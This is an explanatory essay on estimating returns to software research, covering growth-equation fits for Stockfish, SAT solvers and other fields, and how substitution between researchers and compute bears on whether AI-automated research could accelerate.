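Economists describe the link between research and progress with a growth equation. In the version that Erdil and colleagues use, software efficiency A grows at the rate

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ,

where I is research input per year and θ is a constant. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find faster as the software gets better. A larger λ means that extra research in a given year helps more. The returns parameter is

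r = λ/β.

Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by about 2^r, so efficiency roughly doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Research input for Stockfish was measured by the number of Fishtest tests per day. For the other fields, it was measured by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
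|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Not constant | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and "efficiency" in that row refers to how many trials the program needs. The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals.

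The Stockfish estimate uses 255 data points, and there is some evidence that more testing speeds up progress (p = 0.004). Each of the other estimates rests on a single long-run rate of improvement, so the data can't be used to test whether the equation fits. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that software research is rarely measured as often as it is in chess.

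The SAT estimate is especially weak. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware doubles every two years, and they gave solvers the same doubling time because Fichte and colleagues had stated that better solvers mattered at least as much as better hardware. But the experiment behind that statement counted solved problems and did not measure speed-ups.

Even the chess estimate depends on how Elo gains are converted into compute. Erdil and colleagues assume that every doubling of compute adds about 99 Elo, but in an older test by Stockfish's developers, a doubling added about 73. Using 73 would raise the estimated efficiency gains and bring r to about 1.1.

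The fitted values for Stockfish, β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, give a rough idea of what would happen if testing stopped growing. With constant input, the equation has the solution

A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β),

where efficiency starts at 1 and g is its initial growth rate. An increase of 55% a year corresponds to g = ln 1.55, or 0.44. After ten years, efficiency would be about 11 times its starting level. If the number of tests kept growing by 23% a year, it would be about 20 times. Growth slows in both cases because improvements get harder to find, but freezing the tests costs about half of the ten-year gain.

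This is only an illustration. Each test needs both a developer's idea and the compute to try it, so we can't separate the effects of ideas and compute by counting tests. Developers may also have run more tests because they saw promising ideas, in which case some of the progress caused the testing.

### Why leaving out compute raises the estimate

If efficiency grows because laboratories hire more researchers and also give them more chips, a study that counts only the researchers will attribute the chips' contribution to them too and overestimate r. Erdil and colleagues warn that studies of software can make this mistake by leaving out the compute used for experiments.

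An automatically generated summary of the forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives figures for a leading AI laboratory. If they are continuous yearly rates, research compute grows at 1.3 (3.7× a year), research labor at 0.85 (2.3×) and software efficiency at 1.1 (3×). Counting only labor gives

r = 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29.

The post weights compute at about two-thirds and labor at one-third. Total research input then grows at (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15, and r falls to 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. If compute stops growing, each 1% increase in labor raises total input by only about a third of a percent, so the effective return to labor is about 0.32.

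Debates about AI systems improving their own software often depend on whether this return exceeds 1. If it does, better software could add enough AI research labor for progress to accelerate, even without more chips. The post's adjustment puts the return below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also adjusts for compute bottlenecks, and for AI systems getting smarter, but gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The evidence doesn't settle whether the return exceeds 1.

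A study also overstates r if it attributes the whole measured efficiency gain to new research. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain came from using a few old inventions at larger scale, as training compute grew. Epoch AI points out that most existing estimates have this flaw, but also that many assume software progress of only 3× a year. If the true rate is 10×, with the same growth in inputs, r is about 2.1 times as high as those estimates (ln 10 / ln 3).

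### Can researchers replace experiments?

The weights of two-thirds and one-third assume a particular relationship between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure that relationship using the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. Their formula for research effort is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is research labor and γ sets their relative importance.

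Suppose γ is one half, compute (K) stays fixed at 1 unit, and labor rises from 1 unit to 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes a product of powers, it rises 10-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort doesn't double, and no amount of extra labor could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measure research compute in FLOP, they estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2.58, so labor can replace compute fairly easily. When they measure it as the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, they get −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would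 mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

The two answers differ because the price of compute fell per FLOP but rose per large experiment. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher, and companies bought much more compute per employee, as they would if compute and researchers were good substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't do without such experiments.

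Both results have serious weaknesses. The data include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the employee counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments in their second estimate therefore never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

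The first estimate has a different problem. Accounting for the size of the company's models completely changes its result, which should not happen if the estimate describes research correctly. The question remained open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) set aside bottlenecks in experimental compute and left a full account of them to future research.

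### The case that better researchers need fewer experiments

People who think compute will be only a weak bottleneck argue that a laboratory can get more information from the same chips. Better researchers might choose more promising ideas, design cleaner comparisons and stop failed runs earlier. Fishtest, for example, ends tests early when the result is clear. In Prime Intellect's tests of AI agents, the better models stood out mainly for their careful experiments.

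Predicting the results of large runs from small ones could save even more compute. If researchers could reliably predict how a method will work in a full-size model from a run a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model, but note that a constant advantage doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To affect acceleration, researchers would have to keep getting better at prediction.

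Even a brilliant chess programmer needs tens of thousands of games to confirm a gain of 1 Elo. A better programmer could run fewer games only by finding larger improvements, which take fewer games to confirm, or by reliably knowing which changes to accept without a test.

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho describes several ways around the bottleneck. Researchers might find methods that work much better at a given amount of training compute, or many small improvements that work at every scale. They might also improve the data, including the practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error. He doubts that large gains of the first two kinds are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already. Still, he sees about a 15% chance that software efficiency will improve roughly 100,000-fold in a year once AI systems can automate AI research.

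Near-frontier experiments have come to need more compute partly because frontier models keep growing. If a freeze on training compute stopped that growth, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Barnett's trend of 2.53× a year might then slow or stop.

### If compute grows more slowly

The same equation gives a rough forecast of software progress if research compute grows more slowly. The next table uses the forum post's growth rates and weights, and assumes that research labor keeps growing 2.3× a year. The last column shows the rate that software progress would eventually approach.

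| Growth in research compute | Growth rate of total research input | Eventual software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7× a year | 1.15 | 3.0× a year |
| 1.9× a year | 0.72 | 2.0× a year |
| None | 0.28 | 1.3× a year |

A laboratory whose compute stopped growing would still have all its chips, so progress would at first continue at nearly the old rate. It would then slow gradually as the remaining improvements became harder to find.

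The starting rate of 3× a year matches an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose 2025 work is about slower compute growth. Epoch AI gives their 95% interval as 2× to 40×. With the same growth in inputs, starting rates across that interval give 1.2× to 2.5× a year in the last row, compared with 1.3× for a starting rate of 3×.

The result also depends on how easily labor can replace compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, labor can't replace compute, so hiring more researchers wouldn't help once compute stopped growing, and software progress would keep slowing instead of settling at 1.3× a year. If their first estimate is right, the eventual rate would be higher than the table shows. If the number of researchers also stopped growing, progress would keep slowing under either estimate, as in the Stockfish example.
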